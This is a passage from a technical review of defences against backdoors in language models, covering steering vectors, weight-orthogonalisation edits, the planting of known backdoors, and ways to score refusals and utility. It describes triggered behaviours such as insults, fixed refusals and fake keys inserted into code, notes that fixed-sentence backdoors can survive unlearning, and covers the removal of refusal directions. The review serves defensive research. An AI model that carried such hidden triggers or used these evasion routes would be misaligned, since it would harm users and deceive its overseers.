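The task was for Gemma 3 12B to choose the risky option when a trigger was present and the safe one otherwise. Instead of fine-tuning the model, the researchers trained a single vector and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new examples of the same kind, the steered model chose correctly almost every time.

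Their tentative explanation is that the vector changes which tokens the model attends to. An attention head scores an earlier token by comparing a query from the current token with a key $k$ from the earlier one. Leaving out a scaling factor, adding $v$ to the current token's activation $h$ changes the score to

$$\big(W_Q(h+v)\big)\cdot k = (W_Q h)\cdot k + (W_Q v)\cdot k$$

The vector is the same on every prompt, but the last term also depends on $k$. Suppose it is 5 for the trigger token and 0 for all others. If the prompt has ten tokens with equal scores, each receives a tenth of the head's attention. The vector raises the trigger's share to

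$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+9}\approx 0.94$$

The head then carries over mostly information from the trigger, which may push the model towards risk. Without the trigger, all the scores stay equal and nothing changes.

To test this, the researchers replaced the steered model's queries at the last token with those of the unsteered model. When they did this at every layer, the trigger stopped working, which they call preliminary evidence. In a harder test, neither the vector nor ordinary fine-tuning enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor.

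If real backdoors sometimes work in this way, the choice of comparison matters. A defender who compares triggered with ordinary prompts in the same model will not see $v$ at the point where it enters, because it is there in both cases:

$$(h_{\text{triggered}} + v) - (h_{\text{ordinary}} + v) = h_{\text{triggered}} - h_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Comparing the backdoored model with a clean copy on the same prompt would reveal the vector. Later in the network, either comparison would show the trigger's effects, and the difference-in-means might still find something to steer, but it would be an effect of the vector rather than the vector itself.

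### What the defender must already have

The methods differ in what they require, and the most effective ones often require things that a real defender wouldn't have.

| Method | Trigger of the backdoor to be suppressed | Clean copy of the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE features (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Not needed | Needed to find the features | An SAE for the model and related backdoors with known triggers |
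| Difference-in-means (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Not needed | Not needed | A related backdoor with a known trigger |
| Trigger features (Antoun and colleagues) | Needed | Not needed | SAEs trained on the backdoored model |
| Backdoor vector (Yu and colleagues) | Needed | Not needed | The output that the trigger produces |

A defender who knows the trigger can block any prompt that contains it. Steering may still help if the trigger is a style or a topic, which is harder to filter, or if other people will run the model without the filter. A defender with a clean copy of the model could use that instead, unless the suspect model has since learned something valuable.

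Shared features come closest to what a defender needs, because finding them doesn't require the suspect backdoor's trigger. The defender could plant several backdoors in a clean model, find the features they share, and suppress those features in the suspect model. However, all the models Mahmoud and colleagues steered came from the same base model. They also used the suspect backdoor's trigger to measure success. Without that trigger, a defender couldn't tell which feature to suppress, how strongly to suppress it, or whether the suppression had worked.

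In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues plant known backdoors in the compromised model, so they do not need a clean copy. They report that the known and unknown backdoors then group together in the model's activations. This supports the idea of a shared internal state, although their defence relies on further training and not on steering alone.

To approximate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on text that didn't contain it. These SAEs still had features that detected triggers and others that changed the output language. However, in the best valid test, removing features lowered the French rate only from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. They also used triggered prompts to select the features, which such an auditor couldn't do.

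A defender could limit the side effects by steering only when a detector flags a prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a detector on the features of the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it to the other backdoors. Given one triggered and one ordinary prompt, it scored the triggered one higher 60% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. For the weight-edited backdoor in the 8B Qwen model, the figure was 52%. A detector this weak would leave many triggered prompts unsteered or steer many ordinary ones.

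### Backdoors that act through written reasoning

Mahmoud et al., Antoun et al. and Yu et al. all judged their interventions by the model's answer or continuation. None of them tested whether steering removes a planted step from a chain of thought. For their country backdoor, Mahmoud et al. used data in the style of *Thought Crime*, which studied reasoning models, but they counted only whether the response was harmful.

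*When Backdoors Speak* (2024) found that backdoored models gave consistently worse explanations for triggered inputs than for clean ones. A trigger can thus affect how a model explains its decision as well as the decision itself. This is only indirect evidence about written reasoning, because explaining a decision differs from reasoning towards one. The experiments also did not involve steering.

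A reasoning backdoor would probably be harder to suppress with a single intervention at the end of the prompt, which is how Yu and colleagues apply their vector. The planted step may come hundreds of tokens later, and the trigger stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it again at each new token. Steering throughout the reasoning would address this but might do more damage to general ability, as ablation did in the reasoning models that Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tested.

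If the bad step were already in the text, steering only the answer would come too late. The model might still follow that step, just as Yang and colleagues' model often followed its original reasoning despite steering.

The results may carry over better to backdoors like those of Chang and colleagues, in which the reasoning is harmless and only the answer is corrupt. In these backdoors, the trigger's effect has to reach the answer through the activations, as it does in the backdoors that researchers have already tested with steering. To check whether the results carry over, researchers would need to score the reasoning and the answer separately and confirm that the model can still solve ordinary problems.

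## Can editing the weights remove a backdoor?

Steering does not remove a backdoor from a model's weights, so a developer who wants to share a repaired model must edit them. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) used weight orthogonalisation, the edit that Arditi and colleagues had used to remove refusal. Across six backdoors, it lowered the average attack success rate from about 99% to 1.7% in a Gemma model and 5.0% in a Qwen model. The defender had to know the trigger to use this method.

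### Estimating the backdoor's direction

The defender needs the model's weights, the trigger and the rule for placing it in a prompt, but not the poisoned training data or a clean copy of the model. Running prompts that contain the trigger is enough to show what the backdoor does.

Kim and colleagues took 100 ordinary prompts, made a triggered copy of each, and let the backdoored model answer all 200. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over every token of the answers. If $\mu_t$ is the average for triggered prompts, $\mu_o$ the average for ordinary ones and $\delta = \mu_t - \mu_o$, the backdoor direction is

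$$b = \frac{\tilde b}{\lVert \tilde b\rVert}, \qquad \tilde b = \delta - \frac{\mu_o\cdot\delta}{\lVert\mu_o\rVert^2}\,\mu_o$$

The direction $b$ is the difference-in-means without the part that lies along the ordinary average, so removing $b$ should take little away from a typical ordinary answer. After a simple version of the edit, one Gemma backdoor still worked 100% of the time when the direction came only from the last token of the prompt, compared with 5.5% when the direction was averaged over all the answer tokens.

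One backdoor makes the model give a fixed refusal when the trigger is present, so comparing its triggered and ordinary answers would mostly measure refusal. For this backdoor, the researchers instead placed the model's answer to the ordinary prompt after both versions of the prompt. The difference in activations then came from the trigger rather than the wording of the answer.

### Protecting legitimate refusal

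Mahmoud and colleagues left open whether suppressing a backdoor also weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests. In this study it did, even for a backdoor that only made the model insult the user. Removing $b$ alone raised the share of harmful prompts that received harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points in Gemma and 12.8 in Qwen.

To prevent this, Kim and colleagues estimated four perpendicular refusal directions from pairs of refused and answered harmful prompts. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $R$, the edit to a writing matrix $W$ is

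$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\mathsf T}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = b - R\,R^{\mathsf T}b$$

The vector $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction $b$ that is perpendicular to every refusal direction, so the edit leaves the matrix's output along those directions unchanged. Since $b\cdot u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, the edited matrix's output has no component along $b$.

In two dimensions, let $b = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, let refusal be the direction $(1,\ 0)$, and let a part of the model write $(2,\ 1)$. Ordinary orthogonalisation turns this into $(0.8,\ -0.6)$ and cuts the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. The protected edit has $u = (0,\ 0.8)$ and gives

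$$(2,\ 1) - \frac{2}{0.64}\,(0,\ 0.8) = (2,\ -1.5)$$

The result has no component along $b$, because $0.6\times 2 - 0.8\times 1.5 = 0$, and the refusal component is still 2. But the protected edit had to move the vector by 2.5, compared with 2 for the ordinary edit. This change grows as $b$ overlaps more with refusal. If $b$ lay entirely within the refusal directions, no edit could generally remove the component along $b$ and leave refusal unchanged. For the fixed-refusal backdoor in Qwen, the paper gives the overlap as 0.73 in one place and 0.86 in another. The protected edit would then be about 1.5 or 2 times as large as the ordinary one, respectively.

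The researchers edited only the middle and later layers, with a different direction for each. The edit is therefore not exactly equivalent to directional ablation, and anything earlier layers write along $b$ stays in the residual stream. Editing all the layers removed the insult backdoor from Gemma completely, but raised the average loss on ability tests from 0.2% to 4.1%.

Editing one layer also changes the input to later layers, so refusal can still change. The team therefore edited the layers in order and added a small correction after each. In the test on Gemma's insult backdoor, protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise in harmful answers from 14.0 to 11.6 percentage points, protecting four reduced it to 6.7, and adding the corrections reduced it to 5.8. The corrections therefore made a difference of only six or seven of the 749 test prompts. Most of the benefit came from protecting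 several directions, which fits the earlier evidence that refusal involves more than one direction.

### What the edit left behind

The team planted three behaviours in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B: the insult, the fixed refusal, and a fake secret key inserted into computer code. Each had two versions, one triggered by a made-up word in the prompt and the other by a statement of the year before the prompt. Each pair of figures in the table gives the attack success rate for the word, then for the year. The last column shows a rival defence that fine-tuned the model on 100 prompts containing the trigger, paired with normal answers.

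| Backdoor | No defence | Weight edit | Fine-tuning with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult | 100% / 100% | 3.0% / 0.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemma, fixed refusal | 100% / 100% | 0% / 6.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| Gemma, key in code | 98.5% / 98.5% | 0% / 0% | 84.0% / 91.5% |
| Qwen, insult | 100% / 100% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 0% |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 97.5% / 99.0% | 11.5% / 15.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
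| Qwen, key in code | 99.0% / 99.0% | 0% / 0% | 85.5% / 90.0% |

The edit's lower average comes entirely from the code backdoors, where the comparison with fine-tuning was uneven. The team estimated the edit's direction from coding prompts but fine-tuned on everyday instructions. These backdoors insert the key only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code, so most of the fine-tuning examples would not have activated them. Fine-tuning on triggered coding prompts might have worked much better.

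Some of the small attack success rates that remained after editing reflect the scoring. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained certain words, and for one insult backdoor in Gemma, 3.0% of answers contained them both with and without the trigger. The fixed refusals that remained in Qwen are more serious, because the rate without the trigger was at most 1.5%. The word list for refusals was broad enough to catch many reworded ones, which the exact-sentence measure in Yu and colleagues' experiments missed. For the code backdoor, however, only the exact key counted, so a slightly altered key would have been scored as a successful repair. The researchers didn't score whether the edited models answered triggered prompts well.

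The edit had little effect on general utility. The average score on five benchmarks fell by a relative 0.48% in Gemma and 0.72% in Qwen, and predictions on ordinary prompts shifted far less than after fine-tuning. But Kim and colleagues measured these changes against the backdoored models, and the poisoning seems to have already damaged some of them. One Qwen model with the insult backdoor averaged 64.2% before any defence and 63.1% after the edit, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 66.6% and another defence to 68.9%. Because the edit is designed to change as little as possible, it also leaves any other damage from the poisoning in place.

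The effect on safety varied between models. The rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points in the Gemma models and fell by an average of 3.7 in the Qwen models. The Qwen average fell because of one model, where the rate dropped from 57.0% to 28.5%. In the other five Qwen models, it rose by an average of 1.2 points. The largest increase, from 6.8% to 15.9%, was in a Gemma model with the fixed refusal.

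The edit also lowered the success rate of an insult backdoor in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 100% to 0.5%. In versions of the two smaller models where the backdoor was trained into all the weights, instead of a small added set, the success rates after the edit were 5.0% and 2.0%.

### Why editing beat steering in image models

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) directly compared weight orthogonalisation with steering. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and typically reads its classification from an extra summary token. The researchers studied 33 models with backdoors that made them assign triggered images to a class the attacker chose. In these models, they computed a direction from the average difference between images with and without the trigger.

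Before any intervention, the models classified 2.1% of triggered images correctly. Subtracting the direction at the summary token raised this to 21.3%, subtracting a separate vector at every token raised it to 53.8%, and orthogonalising the weights raised it to 64.7%. The weight edit also lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, with rates below 5% for every attack except one, whose trigger was a faint picture blended across the whole image. After the edit, accuracy was 82.0% on clean images. It may have been lower on triggered images partly because the trigger itself distorts the image.

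One likely reason for the gap is that the component along the direction varies between images. If two triggered images have components of 1 and 5, subtracting the average of 3 leaves −2 and 2, while removing the component leaves zero in both. The researchers also steered at only one layer, and the trigger was still in the image, so later layers could write the signal again. The weight edit prevented every layer from writing it. The edit needs a direction with as many dimensions as a single token's vector, so it presumably used one from the summary token, but it acted on all tokens.

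Karayalçin and colleagues note that steering is often very sensitive to its settings, and that they didn't tune those settings or steer at several layers. Their results therefore don't show that changing the weights is inherently stronger than changing the activations. Arditi and colleagues' proof implies that directional ablation at every layer and token would have had the same effect as the edit.

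The edit did some damage that barely shows in overall accuracy. In one model that sorts images into 100 classes, accuracy on one class, apparently the attacker's target, fell from 90% to zero. In another it fell from 75% to 14%. Overall accuracy dropped by only 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively, because each class makes up about 1% of the images. The attack can't succeed on a model that never chooses the target class, so part of the apparent repair in these cases may be the loss of that class.

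### Planting known backdoors to reach an unknown one

Lin and colleagues removed backdoors without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. They began by fine-tuning the suspect model to give one harmless stock phrase in response to either of two triggers of their own. At the same time, they pulled the final-layer activations for the two triggers together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}\big(\lVert h_i-\mu_1\rVert^2 + \lVert h_i-\mu_2\rVert^2\big)$$

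where $h_i$ is the activation on a prompt with trigger $k$, $n_k$ is the number of such prompts, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages for the two triggers. The unknown trigger does not appear in this formula. Yet after the training, its activations lay close to those of the planted triggers, which the researchers call aggregation. The unknown trigger also tended to produce the defender's stock phrase instead of the attacker's output.

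In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to answer normally when it saw the triggers they had planted. If the model now treats the unknown trigger like the planted ones, this training should correct its response to all three. In one example, the attacker's trigger had made the model open its answer with "Aha". After the first stage, the model gave the stock phrase instead, and after the second it gave a plain, correct answer.

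The closeness of the activations is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A model's final-layer activation largely determines the next word, so triggers that produce the same phrase will have similar activations there, whatever happened in earlier layers. In the middle layers, the triggers' activations followed different paths. Intervening on single attention heads gives better evidence. Making a head in an important layer spread its attention evenly reduced the original backdoor's success by 40% on average before the other backdoors were planted and by 94% afterwards. The important layer had also changed to one that the planted backdoors used.

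In the main test, the backdoor added "Aha" to the start of answers about a text's sentiment. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over three triggers (a word, a phrase and a long passage).

| Model | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | Planting, then correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

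Accuracy on the sentiment task rose slightly in all three models, and MMLU scores improved by about half a point on average. The method also reduced the attack success rate to 8.25% or less for backdoors planted by preference training or by direct changes to the weights. But 23% of attacks still worked when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words. The defender still needs clean training examples, and in the main test these came from the same sentiment task as the backdoor.

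Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing one backdoor removes others. They trained six models, each containing up to eight backdoors, to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the text to German, capitals or lower case also suppressed one that switched it to French, while training on similar text without triggers did not. But in all the models studied, two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the other kinds. An attacker might therefore evade this kind of defence by planting a fixed insult or refusal. The result doesn't contradict the one from Lin and colleagues, because Bouger and colleagues did not first train their backdoors towards a common answer, and that stage may be what makes the removal spread.

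To explain why some removals spread, they measured how far each removal moved the activations in each attention head and MLP, and compared two removals $i$ and $j$ by

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d_i^{\,\ell} - \bar d_j^{\,\ell}\big|$$

where $\bar d_i^{\,\ell}$ is the average size of the change that removal $i$ makes in component $\ell$. They report that removals can carry over when this distance is small. The measure compares only the sizes of the changes, however, so two removals that moved a component equally far in opposite directions would count as identical.

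*Plato's Form* (2026) uses known backdoors to edit the weights more directly. It builds a prototype from pairs of clean and backdoored models, locates the layers of the suspect model that match it, and suppresses the matching components. When the suspect model was clean, the match was weak and the procedure preserved the model's performance, which matters to a defender who isn't sure there is a backdoor.

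### Knowledge, permanence and proof of removal

| | Steering along a backdoor direction | Editing out the direction | Planting and removing known backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger to be removed | Needed to estimate its own direction | Needed | Not needed |
| Duration | While someone applies it | Saved in the weights | Saved in the weights |
| Main risk | Wrong strength or layer; damaged answers | Weaker refusal of harmful requests | Side effects of fine-tuning; a planted backdoor that survives |
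| Possible check | Run triggered prompts | Run triggered prompts | Run prompts with the planted triggers |

A change saved in the weights can still be reversed. Kim and colleagues did not test whether later fine-tuning brings a backdoor back, or whether an attacker could design a backdoor that survives their edit.

A defender who knows the trigger can test the repair but cannot prove it complete. A backdoor that still worked 1.5% of the time would produce no successes in 200 prompts with probability $0.985^{200}\approx 0.05$, so a measured rate of 0% does not rule out a backdoor that still works occasionally. If the defender recovered the trigger with a detection tool and got it slightly wrong, both the edit and the test may miss the real one. A defender who plants known backdoors can confirm only that those are gone, and the fixed-sentence backdoors that survived in the experiments by Bouger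 and colleagues show that this check can be misleading.

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested backdoors that act through a chain of thought. A weight edit applies at every token, so it would remain active throughout the reasoning. The closest evidence comes from the code backdoor, whose key appeared inside a longer program. The edit suppressed this backdoor in all 800 triggered prompts. A planted reasoning step would probably be harder to remove, because its wording can vary and its direction may overlap with ordinary reasoning, as the fixed refusal overlapped with legitimate refusal. The edit would then have to preserve the model's ability to reason as well as its ability to refuse.

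## How are success and general ability measured?

Every success rate depends on a rule for deciding which answers count, and that rule can misclassify some answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, 3.0% of one model's answers counted as insults even without the trigger. A claim that an edit leaves a model otherwise intact also depends on which abilities the researchers test and how many questions they ask.

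### Scoring refusals

The simplest way to score refusals is to search for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues used a list of twelve, including "I apologize" and "I am unable to", and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of them. This works for the formulaic refusals of ordinary chat models but can misclassify other answers. When they asked an edited Llama-3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it replied helpfully that there is none. The phrase search counted this as a failure to refuse, while their safety classifier correctly marked the answer as safe.

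Reasoning models refuse in more varied words, which makes phrase matching much less reliable. Yang and colleagues labelled 50 responses to harmful requests by hand and compared the labels with the results of two automatic scorers.

| Scorer | Agreement with human labels | Refusals recognised | Non-refusals recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 68% | 36% | 100% |
| Safety classifier | 86% | 84% | 88% |

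These percentages imply that the sample contained 25 refusals and 25 other answers. The phrase search found 9 of the refusals, and the classifier found 21.

The resulting distortion follows a simple equation, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models that act as judges. Let $\theta$ be the true share of requests a model complies with, $q_1$ the share of compliant answers that the scorer recognises, and $q_0$ the share of refusals that it recognises. The rate the scorer reports is then

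$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term counts compliance that the scorer labels correctly, and the second counts refusals that it labels as compliance. The table applies this equation to the error rates that Yang and colleagues found.

| True compliance | Reported by phrase matching | Reported by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 16% |
| 40% | 78% | 45% |
| 90% | 96% | 81% |

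Phrase matching overstates compliance at every level shown, and it also makes differences in compliance look smaller. If a defence lowered true compliance from 90% to 40%, phrase matching would show a drop of only 18 percentage points, and the classifier would show a drop of 36.

If the error rates are known, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, together with a confidence interval. Researchers estimate the two error rates from a sample that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The denominator is 0.36 for phrase matching, so an error of one point in the reported rate becomes 2.8 points in the corrected rate. It is 0.72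 for the classifier, so the same error becomes 1.4 points.

The experiments on reasoning models show why a small labelled sample isn't enough. With full steering, Yang and colleagues reported 94% compliance. If the classifier produced that figure, correcting it with the classifier's own error rates gives

$$\frac{0.94+0.84-1}{0.84+0.88-1}\approx 1.08$$

A compliance rate of 108% is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be inaccurate. One likely reason is the small sample, because a recognition rate of 88% based on 25 answers has a standard error of 6.5 points. The paper is also inconsistent about which scorer it used for the main results, although the comparison with human labels favours the classifier.

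Another possible reason is that the classifier makes different errors on steered text. Reusing one set of error rates for several models is valid only if the classifier is equally accurate on all of them, and steering may change its accuracy by making answers vague or incoherent. Researchers can avoid this problem by labelling a sample of answers from each steered model.

An alternative correction, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the scorer only for an adjustment:

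$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the compliance rate that people found in the labelled sample. The two $\hat p$ terms are the scorer's rates on the test answers and on the labelled sample, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the scorer. Suppose people find 50% compliance in the labelled sample, and the scorer's rates are 70% on the test answers and 52% on the labelled sample. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is $50+(70-52)=68\%$. If the scorer were useless, $\lambda$ could be zero, and the estimate would use only the human labels.

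Two safety classifiers can also give different results, even when they come from the same family. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied attacks in which someone else writes the opening words of a model's answer, and scored the same responses with two versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3. For an 8B Qwen model, the attack success rate was 47.6% with the smaller version and 61.3% with the larger one. For Llama 3.1 8B, even the direction of the change after one kind of fine-tuning depended on the classifier. The success rate fell by 2.9 points with the smaller version and rose by 3.3 points with the larger one.

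Scoring a backdoor's output by searching for one exact sentence has the same weakness. If the model rewords the triggered refusal, the search can miss it and wrongly count the backdoor as neutralised.

### Knowledge, arithmetic and truthfulness

Studies of edited models most often measure general utility with four public benchmarks. MMLU contains about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions from school tests. GSM8K contains school math word problems that take several steps to solve. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception.

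Arditi and colleagues ran all four on their models before and after weight orthogonalisation. The table shows both sets of accuracy scores for the largest model in each of the five families.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
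| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

For the models in the table, MMLU scores changed by at most 1.4 points, and ARC and GSM8K scores rose or fell by similarly small amounts. The average across models obscures a clear loss in Qwen 7B, which is not in the table. Its score fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K and by two points on MMLU. Yi 34B also lost 1.3 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which person or thing a sentence refers to. The researchers found that these drops and Yi's drop on MMLU were statistically significant.

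TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models, including the five in the table. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the probability of 13 falls would be $2^{-13}$, or about 1 in 8,000. The results aren't fully independent, since the models answered the same questions and some share a developer, but chance is still a poor explanation.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA overlaps with the subjects models tend to refuse, because its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. Given a TruthfulQA question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unedited Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, and the edited version answered differently. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing safety training by fine-tuning lowered scores on the same benchmark.

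If this explanation is right, much of the drop on TruthfulQA happens because the model is more willing to go along with dubious questions, and it loses little knowledge. This can't explain the whole drop, because the optimised directions in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* disabled refusal with a smaller drop.

The researchers ran these benchmarks without the chat template (the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's) to match a public leaderboard. They tested both versions of each model this way, so the comparison is fair, but the scores are a less direct guide to how well the edited models would work in a conversation.

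### Cross-entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

A multiple-choice score changes only when the model picks a different option, so an edit could make a model less certain of every answer without lowering its score. Cross-entropy loss can detect smaller changes of this kind. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

where $p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, as $e^H$. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the probability drops to 0.20, the loss rises to 1.61 and the perplexity to 5.

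The measured loss depends on the choice of text. Arditi and colleagues measured it on web pages, on a public set of chat answers, and on each unedited model's own answers to 100 harmless instructions. They included the models' own answers because some chat models, Gemma 7B in particular, have a high loss on text unlike their own, which makes the effect of an edit harder to interpret. Directional ablation changed the loss less than methods based on activation addition did.

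Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, reversed this test. They let a steered model write, then measured the unsteered model's loss on the text. A high loss means that the text is unusual for the original model. They report cross-entropy instead of perplexity because its changes are easier to interpret as steering gets stronger. Neither fully measures quality, because repetitive text is easy to predict and can have a low loss.

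KL divergence compares two models' predictions directly, without needing a correct next token. If $P(i)$ is the probability that the unedited model gives to token $i$, and $Q(i)$ is the edited model's probability for the same token, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. With only two possible tokens, suppose that the unedited model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the edited model gives 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is

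$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.8}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.037$$

If it gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ here gives 0.51, so researchers need to state which model comes first.

KL divergence and loss are closely related. If a text is a random sample from the unedited model, then the expected rise in loss after the edit equals the average KL divergence over the token positions:

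$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[-\log Q(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[-\log P(y)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

Another reason to measure loss on a model's own answers is that, on other text, the edited model can have a lower loss than the original even though its predictions have changed.

The directions that Arditi and colleagues chose had KL scores ranging from 0.014 in Qwen 14B to 0.092 in Llama-2 13B. These low values are weak evidence that removing refusal is harmless in general, because the researchers had looked for directions that changed little else.

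Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found no such direction in Gemma 3 4B or 12B. In the 4B model, the direction they found had a divergence of 5.6, and they judged that removing it took away much ordinary behaviour along with refusal. In the 12B model, no candidate met even their relaxed limit on KL divergence, and they reached a similar judgement. Yet the 12B model's MMLU score was 71.2% before the edit and 71.3% after, so the edit would have seemed harmless if judged by MMLU alone.

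KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, not whether the change is harmful. An edited model that phrases its answers differently but just as well would also have a high KL divergence.

### Telling a real loss from chance

Nguyen and colleagues tested the general ability of six edited models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, on 1,000 MMLU questions. They compared removing the refusal direction with removing a random direction. The table shows each unedited model's score and the change in percentage points after each edit.

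| Model | Unedited score | Change without refusal direction | Change without random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |

The only drop of any size is in Qwen3 32B, from 74.7% to 72.6%. The researchers describe it as 2.1% of the original score, but it is 2.1 percentage points, or 2.8% of that score. If the two results came from independent sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

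$$\sqrt{\frac{0.747\times0.253}{1000}+\frac{0.726\times0.274}{1000}}\approx 0.0197$$

The drop is therefore about 1.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

But the two results aren't independent, because both versions of the model answered the same questions. Most questions are easy or hard for both versions, so they contribute little to the difference between the scores. A paired test uses only the questions on which one version was right and the other wrong. If the edit turned $b$ correct answers into wrong ones and $c$ wrong answers into correct ones, the test statistic is

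$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

For Qwen3 32B, $b-c$ must be 21. If the edit spoiled 41 answers and corrected 20, then $z\approx 2.7$, which would be good evidence of a real loss. If it spoiled 111 and corrected 90, then $z\approx 1.5$, which could easily be chance. The total scores are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the loss is real.

In the table's other 11 comparisons with an unedited model, the score changes by at most 0.7 points, so this test seems to be much less noisy than the independent calculation assumes. The drop in Qwen3 32B is therefore probably real, though small.

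The scores may also be less reliable than they appear in the table. The model could generate at most four tokens, and the researchers counted the first A, B, C or D among them as its answer. On another sample of 500 questions, which they say they scored the same way, the unedited Qwen3 14B got 75.6% instead of 64.8%. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 11 points, so something else about the test probably differed. If that difference lowered the 64.8% score, it could also have hidden the effects of the edit on that model.

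Chance matters just as much when the measured rate is zero. The usual formula for the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives exactly zero if an attack never succeeds, which makes the result look certain. To find the highest rate that 100 failures in a row leave open, we can ask which true rate would produce such a run only 2.5% of the time, since a 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end:

$$(1-p)^{100}=0.025,\qquad p = 1-0.025^{1/100}\approx 0.036$$

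Zero successes in 100 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.6%. Bringing that limit below 1% would take nearly 370 trials without a success. These limits assume that the scorer never misses a success and that the test prompts are typical of the prompts the model will receive.

### How steering compares with prompting

Researchers usually choose only a few of these measures and report results at only one steering strength. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a broader evaluation suite, SteerScope, and uses its 15 metrics to compare 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The methods include activation steering, fine-tuning, and adding an instruction to the prompt.

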